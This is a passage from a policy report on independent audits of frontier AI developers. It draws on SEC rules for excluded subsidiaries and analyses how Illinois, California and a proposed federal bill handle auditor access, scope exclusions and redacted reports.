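- The company bought the business during the year, and its managers could not assess the business's controls in the time available.
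- The managers name the business and indicate how significant it is to the group's accounts.
- They leave it out for no more than a year after the purchase, and from no more than one annual report.
- The company still discloses any material change to its own controls that results from the purchase.

Companies rely on these staff views, although they are not formal rules. Compliance Week studied the annual reports of nearly 300 large companies and found that 11% had left something out of their control assessments in a single year, usually a new subsidiary. Auditors usually leave out the same business and mention the exclusion in their own reports, because the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) describes their task as an audit of management's assessment.

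Principal Financial Group, a US insurance and retirement company, bought a retirement business from Wells Fargo on 1 July 2019. In its quarterly report for the period to 30 June 2020, *10Q 2020Q2* (2020), it named the business and gave the purchase date. It said it was still evaluating the business's financial controls and had therefore also excluded them from a related evaluation of its procedures for getting required information into its public reports. SEC staff allow such an exclusion for up to a year after a purchase, and the period ended on the last day of that year. Principal's executives wrote that they had evaluated the company's procedures "except as noted below" and had concluded that the procedures were effective. They applied the exception to the evaluation but stated the conclusion without reservation, so a reader in a hurry would remember only that the procedures were effective.

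#### Evidence on how these exclusions turn out

*SOX 404* (2018), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, describes research by Kravet on company takeovers. Kravet found significantly negative stock returns where the buyer had left the acquired business out of its control assessment. According to the post, those buyers were also more likely to restate their accounts and write down the value of what they had bought, and they earned a lower return on their investment. The post relays advice that investors should treat such an exclusion as an early warning.

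This pattern has at least two possible explanations. Managers may leave out businesses they already know to be in disorder, or the disorder may get worse because nobody checks. The correlation alone can't show which is right. If the first explanation is right, disclosing an exclusion helps readers see which businesses the managers are worried about. If the second is right, disclosure warns readers but does not prevent the harm. Either way, an AI auditor should be suspicious when a developer proposes to leave out a particular subsidiary.

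#### What would carry over to AI

The exception is safer in finance than it would be in AI. SEC staff say it covers only the assessment of internal control. The new business's sales, debts and assets remain in the group's accounts, which the auditor still audits, so the auditor could still find a serious error. If an AI auditor leaves out a subsidiary, there may be no other examination of it.

The time limit is worth copying in AI audits. If Ostrand bought a small AI company in October 2027, it could leave the company out of the 2027 audit but not the 2028 one. Ostrand Government would not be eligible, because it is not a new purchase. But a year is long enough to release several models, so an AI version of the exception should also require that the new company get no copy of Ostrand's weights and release no frontier model until someone has examined the company.

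The measure of significance would also have to change. SEC staff do not prescribe one for acquired businesses, but for another kind of exclusion they ask for total and net assets, revenue and net income. A reader would learn little about Ostrand Government from figures like these, and more from knowing that the subsidiary sells one of Ostrand's two versions and holds a complete copy of the weights.

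### Where the SEC does not accept an exclusion

The exception does not cover suppliers. When a company outsources its payroll, SEC staff still hold its managers responsible for assessing the controls over that work, although the managers can rely on a Type 2 report from the supplier's auditor. Under that approach, Ostrand could not leave its cloud provider out of an assessment of who can copy the weights.

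SEC staff allow one exclusion for entities that a company has no power to examine. Accounting rules sometimes require a company to include another entity's figures in its accounts even though it cannot dictate that entity's controls. If the entity existed before 15 December 2003 and the company has neither the right nor the practical ability to assess it, managers may leave it out of their assessment, but they must disclose that they have not evaluated it and that their conclusion does not cover it. The cut-off date presumably reflects an expectation that companies would negotiate access in later arrangements. An AI regulator could similarly accept disclosed exclusions for supplier contracts signed before a certain date and reject them for later ones.

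Staff are much stricter about the annual accounts. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), if an auditor qualifies an opinion because of the scope of the audit, staff treat the required audit as not having happened. A disclaimer or an adverse opinion doesn't satisfy the requirement either. The company's annual report then counts as late, and the company can lose the right to use a simplified form for selling new shares. Staff grant waivers only in rare cases. A listed company that won't let its auditor see something important therefore has to find a way to provide the evidence, because an "except for" opinion won't meet the requirement.

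Managers must likewise conclude that their internal controls are either effective or not effective, without exceptions. If they could not assess something, and it is not on the short list of permitted exclusions, they have to decide whether the gap is serious enough to make the controls ineffective. Auditors can't give an "except for" opinion on internal control either. A scope limitation leads to a disclaimer, which SEC staff expect to be rare and want to discuss before the company files it.

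So the US rules almost never allow a qualified opinion on scope. If an exclusion is on the short list, disclosure is enough. Otherwise, the company has failed to file what the law requires. Supporters of disclosure can fairly cite the exception for acquired businesses, but that exception works because the regulator decides what companies may leave out and for how long. In an AI audit, the developer and the auditor would usually decide that between themselves.

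### The case for disclosure alone

An agreed exclusion should be disclosed rather than qualify the opinion. A qualified opinion means that the auditor found an error or could not get evidence, and neither is true of a party that the auditor agreed not to examine. If auditors also qualified their opinions for agreed exclusions, readers could not tell a developer that blocked its auditor from one that bought a narrower audit. SOC 2 reports already disclose agreed exclusions this way under the carve-out method, under which METR received an unqualified opinion that excluded AWS.

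That comparison holds only if readers know to look for carve-outs. Most readers of SOC 2 reports are customers' auditors and security staff, who review such reports as part of their jobs. A safety audit of a frontier developer will also reach journalists, legislators and hospital managers, many of whom have never heard of a carve-out.

Another reason to prefer disclosure is that auditors cannot compel suppliers. If the cloud provider does not admit customers' auditors, neither Ostrand nor its auditor can do much about it this year, and a qualified opinion would unfairly penalise Ostrand for the provider's policy. But a reader who relies on the claim that only approved staff can copy the weights faces the same risk from the provider's engineers, whoever is to blame for the missing evidence.

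The most practical objection is that routine qualifications would stop being informative. Suppose 20 frontier developers all rent machines from cloud providers that don't admit auditors, and four of them have also left a risky subsidiary out of the audit. If auditors qualified all 20 opinions because of the cloud, an insurer who looked only at the type of opinion couldn't identify those four. If auditors disclosed the lack of cloud access and qualified opinions only for the excluded subsidiaries, the insurer would know which four to ask about.

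But qualifications stay routine only if they have no consequences. If a cloud provider were the reason its 20 largest AI customers all received qualified opinions, it would have a commercial reason to offer better evidence. Qualified opinions on scope are rare among US listed companies largely because the SEC won't accept them. Voluntary AI audits have no regulator that can reject a qualified opinion, so the worry that frequent qualifications would dilute their meaning is justified there. That worry would be weaker under a law that penalised a developer whose opinion was qualified two years in a row.

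### The case for qualification

The main argument for qualification is that the developer usually proposes the scope, chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that in a market of competing AI auditors, speed and low cost will win out over safety. He is criticising a proposal for the government to license private organisations that would certify AI developers. He mainly compares these organisations to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency would not give the top rating, the bank took the package to a more compliant competitor. The agencies also had government certification. Any penalty was years away and never large enough to threaten them, while refusing the work would have lost them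 market share immediately.

Scholl does not discuss agreed exclusions, but his argument applies especially strongly to them. An auditor who tells a client that its model failed a test has to argue over the evidence. Accepting a narrower scope is much easier, because the auditor doesn't have to write anything false, and the smaller job is quicker and cheaper for the client. If one auditor insisted on examining Ostrand Government, Ostrand could hire another that didn't. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance.

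Scholl doubts one reply that supporters of disclosure could make, that customers will punish a developer for a conspicuously narrow audit. He expects some buyers of AI to prefer a lenient certifier, because some of the risk falls on others and because they see light compliance as a sign that the developer is concentrating on features.

A better reply is that the same paid auditor decides whether to qualify the opinion. An auditor willing to leave out Ostrand Government to keep a client would probably also be willing to call it immaterial, and the opinion would stay clean under either rule. Scholl's argument therefore supports fixed rules, which leave the auditor less to decide, more than it supports qualification. He considers one stronger remedy, assigning auditors at random, but points out that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors develop better tests. A regulator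 could preserve some of that competition by fixing the minimum scope and letting auditors compete on how they examine it.

Financial independence would also help. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees, but they suspect that frontier AI has too few developers for such a limit to work. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they examine. Until then, a developer proposing an exclusion will often be negotiating with an auditor that can't easily afford to lose its business.

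Advocates of qualification also doubt that people read scope sections. Ostrand would quote the auditor's conclusion in its press release, newspapers would repeat it, and the exclusion would appear only on page nine. This seems likely, but it is a better argument for moving the exclusion into the conclusion than for changing the type of opinion.

Finally, the excluded party may carry most of the risk. In the earlier theft example, leaving out Ostrand Government put roughly three-quarters of the risk outside the audit. A clean opinion on the remaining quarter seems badly out of proportion. A qualification alone would not fix this, because a reader could not tell from "except for the possible effects of leaving out Ostrand Government" whether the subsidiary accounts for 3% of the risk or 75%.

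#### What the developer claims in public

Much of the disagreement is about which claim the auditor is supposed to judge. If Ostrand publicly claims that all its models pass safety tests, and the auditor examines only the public model, the auditor lacks evidence about part of that claim. The reasoning behind a scope limitation then applies, even though both sides agreed to the exclusion. If Ostrand publicly claims only that its public model passes, the audit covers the whole claim, and a qualification would be confusing.

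Before agreeing to an exclusion, an auditor should collect what Ostrand says about safety on its website, in sales documents and in its published policy, and check whether those statements depend on the party Ostrand wants to leave out. If they do, Ostrand can either correct them or accept a qualified opinion. This check would miss any broader claims Ostrand might make after the audit ends, so the engagement contract could let the auditor publicly correct statements that overstate what the audit covered.

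### What can be published about an exclusion

Both sides assume that readers will at least find out about the exclusion. Brundage and colleagues do not make it entirely clear whether every reader would. They want the audit report to have a scope section that describes the categories of risk assessed, any risks or types of information left out, the reasons for those exclusions and, where appropriate, the limitations of the engagement. The board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Outsiders would get a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company published its own summary, the auditor would attest that it was fair.

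However, Brundage and colleagues write in a footnote about the terms of audit contracts that details about scope "would often not be appropriate to disclose publicly". They would still publish who carried out the assessment, when, why and how. The two passages are compatible if the public gets an outline of the scope and the details stay private, but they don't explain whether an exclusion belongs in the outline or among the details. A summary could truthfully read "we assessed information security at Ostrand AI" without mentioning that the cloud provider was excluded.

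Their other recommendations lean towards publication. They want watchdog groups to check AI assessments against AEF-1, an early standard for evaluations of frontier AI that they say covers scope and limits on access, among other subjects. But their description of the scope section mentions excluded risks and types of information, not excluded companies, so an auditor could follow it fully without mentioning Ostrand Government.

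There are good reasons to keep some details private. A full account of which systems nobody has examined would be useful to a thief. But a reader can judge an exclusion without most of those details:

| Subject | Safe to publish | Better kept for the board and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Type of party | Cloud provider, data contractor or subsidiary | The name of a small supplier that holds sensitive material |
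| Function | Stores the weights and runs the model | Locations, equipment and software |
| Claims affected | Only approved staff can copy the weights | Particular weaknesses that the auditor suspects |
| Reason for the exclusion | The provider admits no customers' auditors | Correspondence and contract terms |
| Who proposed it | The developer, the supplier or the auditor | Names of individual staff |
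| History | The auditor also left it out last year | Security plans for bringing it into a later audit |

For Ostrand's cloud provider, the published statement could be short:

> We did not examine the cloud provider that stores Ostrand's weights and runs its model, because the provider does not admit customers' auditors. Some of its staff may be able to copy the weights. Our conclusion covers only Ostrand's own employees. We also left the provider out of last year's audit.

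Disclosing that an audit excluded a cloud provider would hardly help an attacker, who can assume that a developer rents machines from someone. But naming a small testing contractor with access to an unreleased model could direct attackers to a company with weaker defences than the developer's. "A contractor that tests for biological risks" is enough detail for most readers. The SEC requires companies to name an acquired business that they exclude, and AI auditors should likewise name excluded affiliates. Otherwise, a customer can't tell whether the product they are buying came from a company the auditor didn't examine.

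Leaving a party out of the audit once may reflect a shortage of time, but leaving it out three years running probably means that Ostrand or the supplier doesn't want it examined.

Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redaction to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. A statute that lets developers redact their published audit reports could also list facts about exclusions that they may not remove, which would reduce the number of disputes.

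### Four possible rules

The four rules compared below are options, and no existing auditing standard sets them out for AI audits. In each case, before the 2027 audit begins, Ostrand asks the auditor to exclude either Ostrand Government or the cloud provider.

| Rule | Ostrand Government is left out | The cloud provider is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose only | Clean opinion on Ostrand's safety tests; the scope section mentions the subsidiary | Clean opinion on access to the weights; the scope section mentions the provider |
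| Disclose, and narrow the title and conclusion | "Audit of Ostrand's public model", with a clean opinion on that model | Clean opinion on copying by Ostrand's employees; the same paragraph mentions the provider |
| Qualify when a material input is excluded | Reservation about the government version, or more likely a disclaimer | Disclaimer on the claim about the weights |
| Refuse when the remaining scope would mislead | Accept an audit of the public model; refuse one presented as covering every version | Refuse an audit of the security of the weights; accept one of employee access |

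Requiring only disclosure takes the least work and is the easiest rule to enforce, since anyone can check whether the scope section mentions an exclusion. It would be adequate if only specialists read the reports. For Ostrand, it would produce a headline about safety tests that is wrong about one of the two versions.

Under the "disclose and narrow" rule, the exclusion appears in the words that people quote. An insurer who sees "Audit of Ostrand's public model" has some reason to ask about the other model. The auditor's conclusion is as precise as under the first rule, and nobody has to decide whether the subsidiary is material.

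However, the rule does not push Ostrand to let anyone examine the subsidiary. The company could publish an audit of its public model every year and advertise itself as audited. A time limit like the SEC's would help by letting Ostrand leave an affiliate out of only one report. This limit is reasonable for a subsidiary, because Ostrand can order it to cooperate, but not for a cloud provider that will refuse again next year, unless Ostrand is free to switch providers or renegotiate its contract.

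Another possible rule is that the auditor qualifies the opinion whenever a material input is excluded. For some exclusions, though, a qualified opinion isn't enough. When the claim is as simple as "only approved Ostrand staff can copy the weights", a party that could make it false usually affects the whole claim. The possible effects of excluding that party are then pervasive, and the auditor should disclaim an opinion. Excluding Ostrand Government raises the same difficulty because it sells one of only two versions. A qualified opinion would suit a developer with many similar versions.

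The other problem is that Ostrand can avoid the rule by rewording its claim. If the claim covers only the public model, Ostrand Government is no longer a material input to it, so excluding it gives the auditor no reason to qualify the opinion. The rule therefore works only if someone other than Ostrand sets the claim, such as a legislature, a large customer or an auditor who insists on testing what Ostrand already tells the public.

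Auditors could refuse the engagement, as they already do with some work. In the PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a series of notes for auditors, the regulator explains that a firm's policies should lead it to accept only work it can expect to complete competently, and to consider the risks of each engagement. The ISAE 3000 rule against accepting terms likely to end in a disclaimer is stricter. Neither clearly covers an agreed exclusion, because the auditor may be competent to examine what remains and can expect to give a clean opinion on it.

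A rule for AI audits would have to consider what readers will believe. The auditor could show the proposed title and conclusion to a few people like the intended readers, such as an insurer's analyst and a hospital's purchasing manager, and ask what they think the audit covered. If most of them think it covered the government version, the auditor should change the wording or decline the job.

If an auditor refuses the engagement, Ostrand can take the same terms to another auditor, which is the weakness Scholl describes. An oversight body could reduce this problem by requiring auditors to report which engagements they refuse and why, so that the next auditor would know. Without such a body, refusal protects the refusing auditor's reputation but may do nothing for the public.

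The second rule is the best default for voluntary audits because it corrects the misunderstanding without requiring the auditor to describe an agreed exclusion as a failure to get evidence. When a law or contract fixes the claim, the auditor should treat the exclusion as missing evidence and follow the ordinary rules for qualified opinions and disclaimers. Otherwise, Ostrand could satisfy a legal duty covering all its models by having only the safer one audited. Auditors should refuse an audit only when no honest title and conclusion would give readers useful information.

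An audit of Ostrand's public model passes that test easily. An audit that excludes the cloud provider is a closer case. A conclusion about which Ostrand employees can copy the weights is useful to Ostrand's board, and perhaps to an insurer that has examined the provider separately, but nearly useless to a member of the public who wants to know whether someone could steal the model. An auditor who expects Ostrand to advertise that conclusion as proof that the weights are secure should turn the work down.

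The auditor may also learn something during the work that would have changed the agreement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they go. Suppose the auditor has agreed to leave out Ostrand Government and then finds that the subsidiary's engineers can change the public model's safety filters. The subsidiary now matters even to the narrow claim about the public model. The auditor should ask to examine it, and if Ostrand refuses, the agreed exclusion becomes a scope limitation that Ostrand imposed.

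## What the law lets auditors see and makes developers publish

A developer can negotiate with its auditor over what to leave out, except where a statute sets the terms. A law could also give the auditor access that a contract with the developer would not. How much a law helps an auditor deal with outside companies depends on who must provide access, whether affiliates and suppliers share that duty, what the report must say about gaps in the evidence, and who reads the full report.

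### Illinois

The Illinois law SB 315 requires every "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor once a year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

#### Which companies need an audit

The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If Ostrand AI earned $350 million in 2027 and its affiliate Ostrand Government earned $200 million, Ostrand AI would need an audit because their combined revenue was $550 million.

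Only the developer, not its affiliates, has to hire the auditor and publish the results. On a plain reading, the law counts the subsidiary's revenue but does not require the audit to cover its conduct.

Two of the law's definitions could bring Ostrand Government back under the audit requirement. First, when counting the computing power behind a model, the law adds any later fine-tuning to the original training run. The government version started from a model above the threshold, so it is arguably a frontier model too, and Ostrand Government arguably trains it. Because its parent's revenue counts towards its own total, the subsidiary would then be a large frontier developer itself and need its own audit. On the opposing reading, a company must itself use more than 10²⁶ operations, which fine-tuning rarely takes. Second, the law defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert",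 so the state might treat parent and subsidiary as one developer. These questions will stay open until a court or the state's attorney general takes a position.

Another provision can help auditors notice when a developer moves a model out of the audited company. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. If Ostrand transferred a model to a new company, the renewal would be a clue for the auditor. However, the statement lists the developer's owners but not its subsidiaries or suppliers.

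#### What the auditor can see

The auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The word "materials" is a weakness because the provision gives the auditor no express right to interview anyone or enter a building. Chiodo, an auditor, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. An auditor can argue that the law also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which is hard to produce without interviews.

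The sentence doesn't specify who must grant the access. An auditor probably couldn't use it to force a cloud provider to hand over necessary logs, because the penalties apply only to the developer and only the attorney general can sue.

Even against the developer, enforcement is indirect. The penalties apply to a developer that fails to have an audit done, fails to publish a compliant report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own safety framework, among other failures, but the law doesn't list refusing the auditor a document. The attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the document was not the audit the law requires. A court could impose at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for Ostrand and its subsidiary, and at most $3 million for a later one.

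The developer may also impose security protocols on the auditor, such as a ban on taking notes or on copying or removing materials, or a rule that the auditor reads everything on site. Some of this is reasonable, since an auditor's notes on weight storage would be a target for theft. But financial auditors have to keep records that would let another experienced auditor follow their work. If Ostrand let its auditor read 4,000 access approvals on a screen and forbade notes, the auditor could not show afterwards which approvals were faulty. Ostrand could address this problem by keeping a sealed copy of whatever the auditor examined. The law doesn't specify when a protocol is strict enough to count as a scope limitation.

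#### Duties that depend on other companies

The audit covers all of Section 10 of the law, which requires the developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten subjects and to comply with the framework. For at least four of the ten, another company may hold some of the evidence.

| What the framework must describe | Party that may hold the evidence | What the auditor may need from it |
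|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity that protects unreleased weights | Cloud provider | A record of which of its staff can reach the machines |
| Use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks | Testing contractor | Test logs and network settings |
| How the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Cloud provider and testing contractor | Incident notices, with the dates they were sent |
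| Review of risk assessments before a release | Ostrand Government | Release records for the government version |

The duty on weights is the clearest case. The framework must cover unauthorised transfer of unreleased model weights "by internal or external parties", and a cloud provider's engineers are external parties. "Unreleased" presumably means that the developer has not published the weights. If it meant that the model was not yet on sale, the protection would end at launch, when the model becomes a more attractive target.

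The evidence an auditor needs still depends largely on what the developer wrote in its framework. If Ostrand promises that no cloud engineer can read the weights, the auditor can't confirm compliance without the provider's help. If Ostrand promises only that it "selects reputable cloud providers", a few contracts and a vendor review might be enough. Developers have a reason to promise little, because they can be penalised for breaking their own frameworks.

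Training data is not among the ten subjects, so an Illinois audit does not cover the data contractor unless Ostrand mentions data poisoning in the framework.

An auditor also can't treat a lack of incident reports as evidence that Ostrand's weights are safe. Illinois treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the weights from the cloud provider but had not yet used them, Ostrand would not have to report the theft on that ground.

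#### The report and its readers

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 and explain any material deviations. It also covers the auditor's methods, conflicts of interest and the nature of the information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

The detailed assessment of internal controls must cover the senior staff responsible for implementation "by the large frontier developer, its employees, and its contractors". The auditor therefore has grounds to examine how Ostrand supervises its testing contractor, but no right to visit the contractor.

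The list doesn't require the auditor to report which information they asked for and didn't get. A reader would have to notice that the description of what the auditor reviewed doesn't mention the cloud provider's logs.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, they also get a redacted version. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports that they hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to have some. But the law contains no routine procedure for getting an unredacted report, and the attorney general might have to demand it in an investigation.

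A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. Ostrand could therefore black out a sentence saying that the auditor never saw the cloud provider's logs, and write "cybersecurity" beside it. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether it was a server location or the audit's most important limitation.

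The law protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" but doesn't mention those of suppliers. If a testing contractor's confidential methods appeared in the report, the contractor would have to rely on Ostrand to find another ground for redacting them, so suppliers have reason to settle this point before they cooperate.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Since the audit covers the whole section, the auditor has grounds to check the developer's public statements. If Ostrand advertised that nobody outside the company could copy its weights, knowing that its auditor had been unable to examine the cloud provider, the advertisement might be a deviation that the auditor should report.

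#### Whether auditing standards supply the missing rules

Section 10 does not prescribe a form of opinion or set a rule for scope limitations. It does require audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it is unclear how many of those standards' rules on opinions and scope limitations therefore apply.

In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" is an established name for the AICPA's rules on auditing the accounts of unlisted companies, which include a close equivalent of ISA 705. Courts often give a technical term its technical meaning. If a court did so here, an auditor who could get nothing from the cloud provider would have to qualify the opinion or disclaim one.

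There are good arguments on the other side. The rules were written for audits of financial accounts, and an accountant checking compliance with a law would normally use the AICPA's attestation standards instead. "Consistent with" is also looser than "in accordance with". The law requires the auditor to have competence and experience of working with experts in frontier model safety, but not to be an accountant, so a firm of engineers could read the phrase as a general instruction to work professionally.

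The law is probably best read as requiring an Illinois auditor to follow the principles that make sense in any audit, including not giving a conclusion without enough evidence. Under that reading, Ostrand's auditor could not write that Ostrand "substantially complied" on weight security after the cloud provider had refused all requests. But the auditor would not have to use the word "disclaimer" or put the refusal where readers would see it.

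It is also unclear whether a disclaimer would satisfy the law. SEC staff treat an audit that ends in a disclaimer as if it had not happened. Under that approach in Illinois, Ostrand could face a penalty because of its cloud provider's policy. If Illinois accepted disclaimers without limit, Ostrand could meet its duty every year without the auditor reaching a conclusion about its weights. Accepting a disclaimer only in the first year would give developers time to renegotiate their cloud contracts.

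### California

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires anyone to have an audit. SB 53, the state's main law on frontier developers, requires large ones to publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as the inspiration for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois also added an audit requirement.

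#### SB 813

SB 813 creates an official status for auditors, called "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them by January 2028, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses. Independence includes having no operational or management dependence on that company's affiliates. Affiliates have no other role in the law.

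Designated organisations report every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any developer. The law gives them no right of access. It also states that companies can develop or operate AI in California without hiring one.

The law may have its effect through lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an auditor's examination of it under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Developers would therefore have a reason to buy such audits and to keep them narrow. A court that heard about Ostrand's clean audit would need to ask whether it covered the version that caused the harm.

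Descriptions of SB 813 from before its final amendments are unreliable. A July 2026 analysis for the California Assembly describes an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. Legislators then amended the bill three times in August (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and the enacted law has no such standard.

#### AB 1405

AB 1405 is more useful on gaps in the evidence. From January 2029, an auditor must register with California before conducting a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That presumably means California law, since auditors must list the California laws under which they work. An auditor checking only compliance with the Illinois law might not need to register. But the Illinois and California frameworks overlap, and a developer subject to both would save money by having one auditor check compliance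 with both.

The auditor's report must describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available", according to the text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026). It must also list matters within the scope of the audit that the auditor did not assess. Together these requirements come very close to what accountants call a scope limitation. They don't cover an agreed exclusion, because the excluded party is outside the scope. If Ostrand and its auditor agreed to leave out Ostrand Government, the report would have to describe the scope, but it could do so without naming the subsidiary.

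The law doesn't specify how a gap should affect the auditor's conclusion. Licensed accountants, however, can meet the reporting requirements by covering the same subjects and following the AICPA's attestation standards, which have rules for qualified opinions and disclaimers. Two auditors with identical evidence could therefore produce very different reports. If Ostrand's cloud provider refused all access, an accountant would disclaim an opinion on the weights, but an engineer registered under the same law could write that Ostrand's controls met the requirements and mention the refusal under "limitations". The state agency could remove this difference by regulation, applying the accountants' rule to all auditors.

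AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work. A contractor that designed Ostrand's biological tests could not later audit them.

The report goes to the company that paid for it. Nobody has to publish it or send it to the state, although the auditor must keep it for ten years. CalMatters reports that the public will be able to use the registry to find information about auditors, including their standard procedures, but not their audit results. An auditor who breaks the rules risks removal from the registry, and the state can pass complaints about accountants to their licensing board.

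### The FRONTIER Act

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national audit duty and provide for two kinds of outside examination.

A "large" frontier developer would need an annual audit of whether it complies with its own safety framework. To count as large, it and its affiliates must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

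#### Access under the bill

Much of the annual audit closely follows the Illinois law, but auditors would have wider access. They could see "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary", so they would no longer need the developer's voluntary cooperation to interview staff or test systems directly. IVOs would get the same access, and the security protocols a developer set for them would have to be "narrowly tailored".

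Refusing access would be a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continued. A developer that denied an IVO access to its training records for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. In Illinois, the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, however long the violation lasts.

The duty still belongs only to the developer. The bill's definition of "affiliate" also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Illinois's definition covers direct or indirect control, but the federal text refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it covers a company that Ostrand owns through a holding company but not Ostrand Government, which Ostrand owns directly.

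The bill's emergency powers reach further. If the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order suspending a dangerous model, it would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knew of the order and acted in concert with the developer. That could include a cloud provider that knowingly helped keep the model running. The order would ordinarily cover fine-tuned versions too. The sponsors could use similar language to extend the audit provisions to other companies that handle a model.

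An independent verification organization (IVO) may subcontract part of an assessment. The subcontractor takes on all the IVO's obligations for that part, but the IVO remains fully responsible for the result. This resembles the international rule for group audits.

#### Gaps in the evidence

An IVO would have to describe "any material limitation on scope, access, or information" in its report, along with anything that prevented a thorough assessment. This is broader than AB 1405 because "scope" can include an exclusion that both sides agreed to. The IVO's lead official would also have to certify that the report omits no material information, which would be hard to do if the IVO had left out Ostrand's cloud provider without disclosing the exclusion.

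The bill applies none of this to the annual audit, whose required contents are nearly the same as in Illinois. If Ostrand and its subsidiary earned $550 million in each of three years, or $1.65 billion in total, Ostrand would be a large developer at most, and its auditor would have no express duty to report missing evidence. The omission is a poor choice because smaller developers are probably more likely to have trouble getting anything from a cloud provider.

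IVOs would have another reason to be candid. If a model's catastrophic risks turned out not to be acceptably controlled, the Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence of the IVO that verified it, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the deficiency and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This partly answers Scholl's worry that paid auditors become lenient, because an IVO that overlooked an unexamined cloud provider would risk its business. The bill weakens this incentive by protecting licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

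IVOs would report at least every six months and would have seven days to send a supplemental report after determining that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions fail. The seven-day rule comes close, but it depends on the IVO learning of the change. If the cloud provider moved the weights to a new data centre without telling anyone, the IVO would not know to send a supplemental report.

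#### Who would read the reports

An IVO would send its full report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days. If a federal official, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, thought a redaction was too broad, the department would have 30 days to review it. The permitted grounds for redacting IVO reports include trade secrets in general, not just the developer's, which should reassure suppliers.

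One clause gives federal officials a redacted copy of the annual audit report on request, but another requires a developer that redacts any document to send the department an unredacted copy. The department would therefore see the whole report, which Illinois officials ordinarily would not.

#### Where the bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

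The main dispute is about state laws. The original bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Whether the Illinois audit would count as "new" is debatable. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

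Under that revision, somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. The federal bill is stronger than the Illinois law on access and on gaps in the evidence. The Illinois law addresses overlap by letting a developer comply through a federal law the state has designated, provided the federal audits are substantially equivalent or stricter.

The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for frontier safety legislation but considers the legislation's scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership, is drafting a separate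 bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### The White House accord

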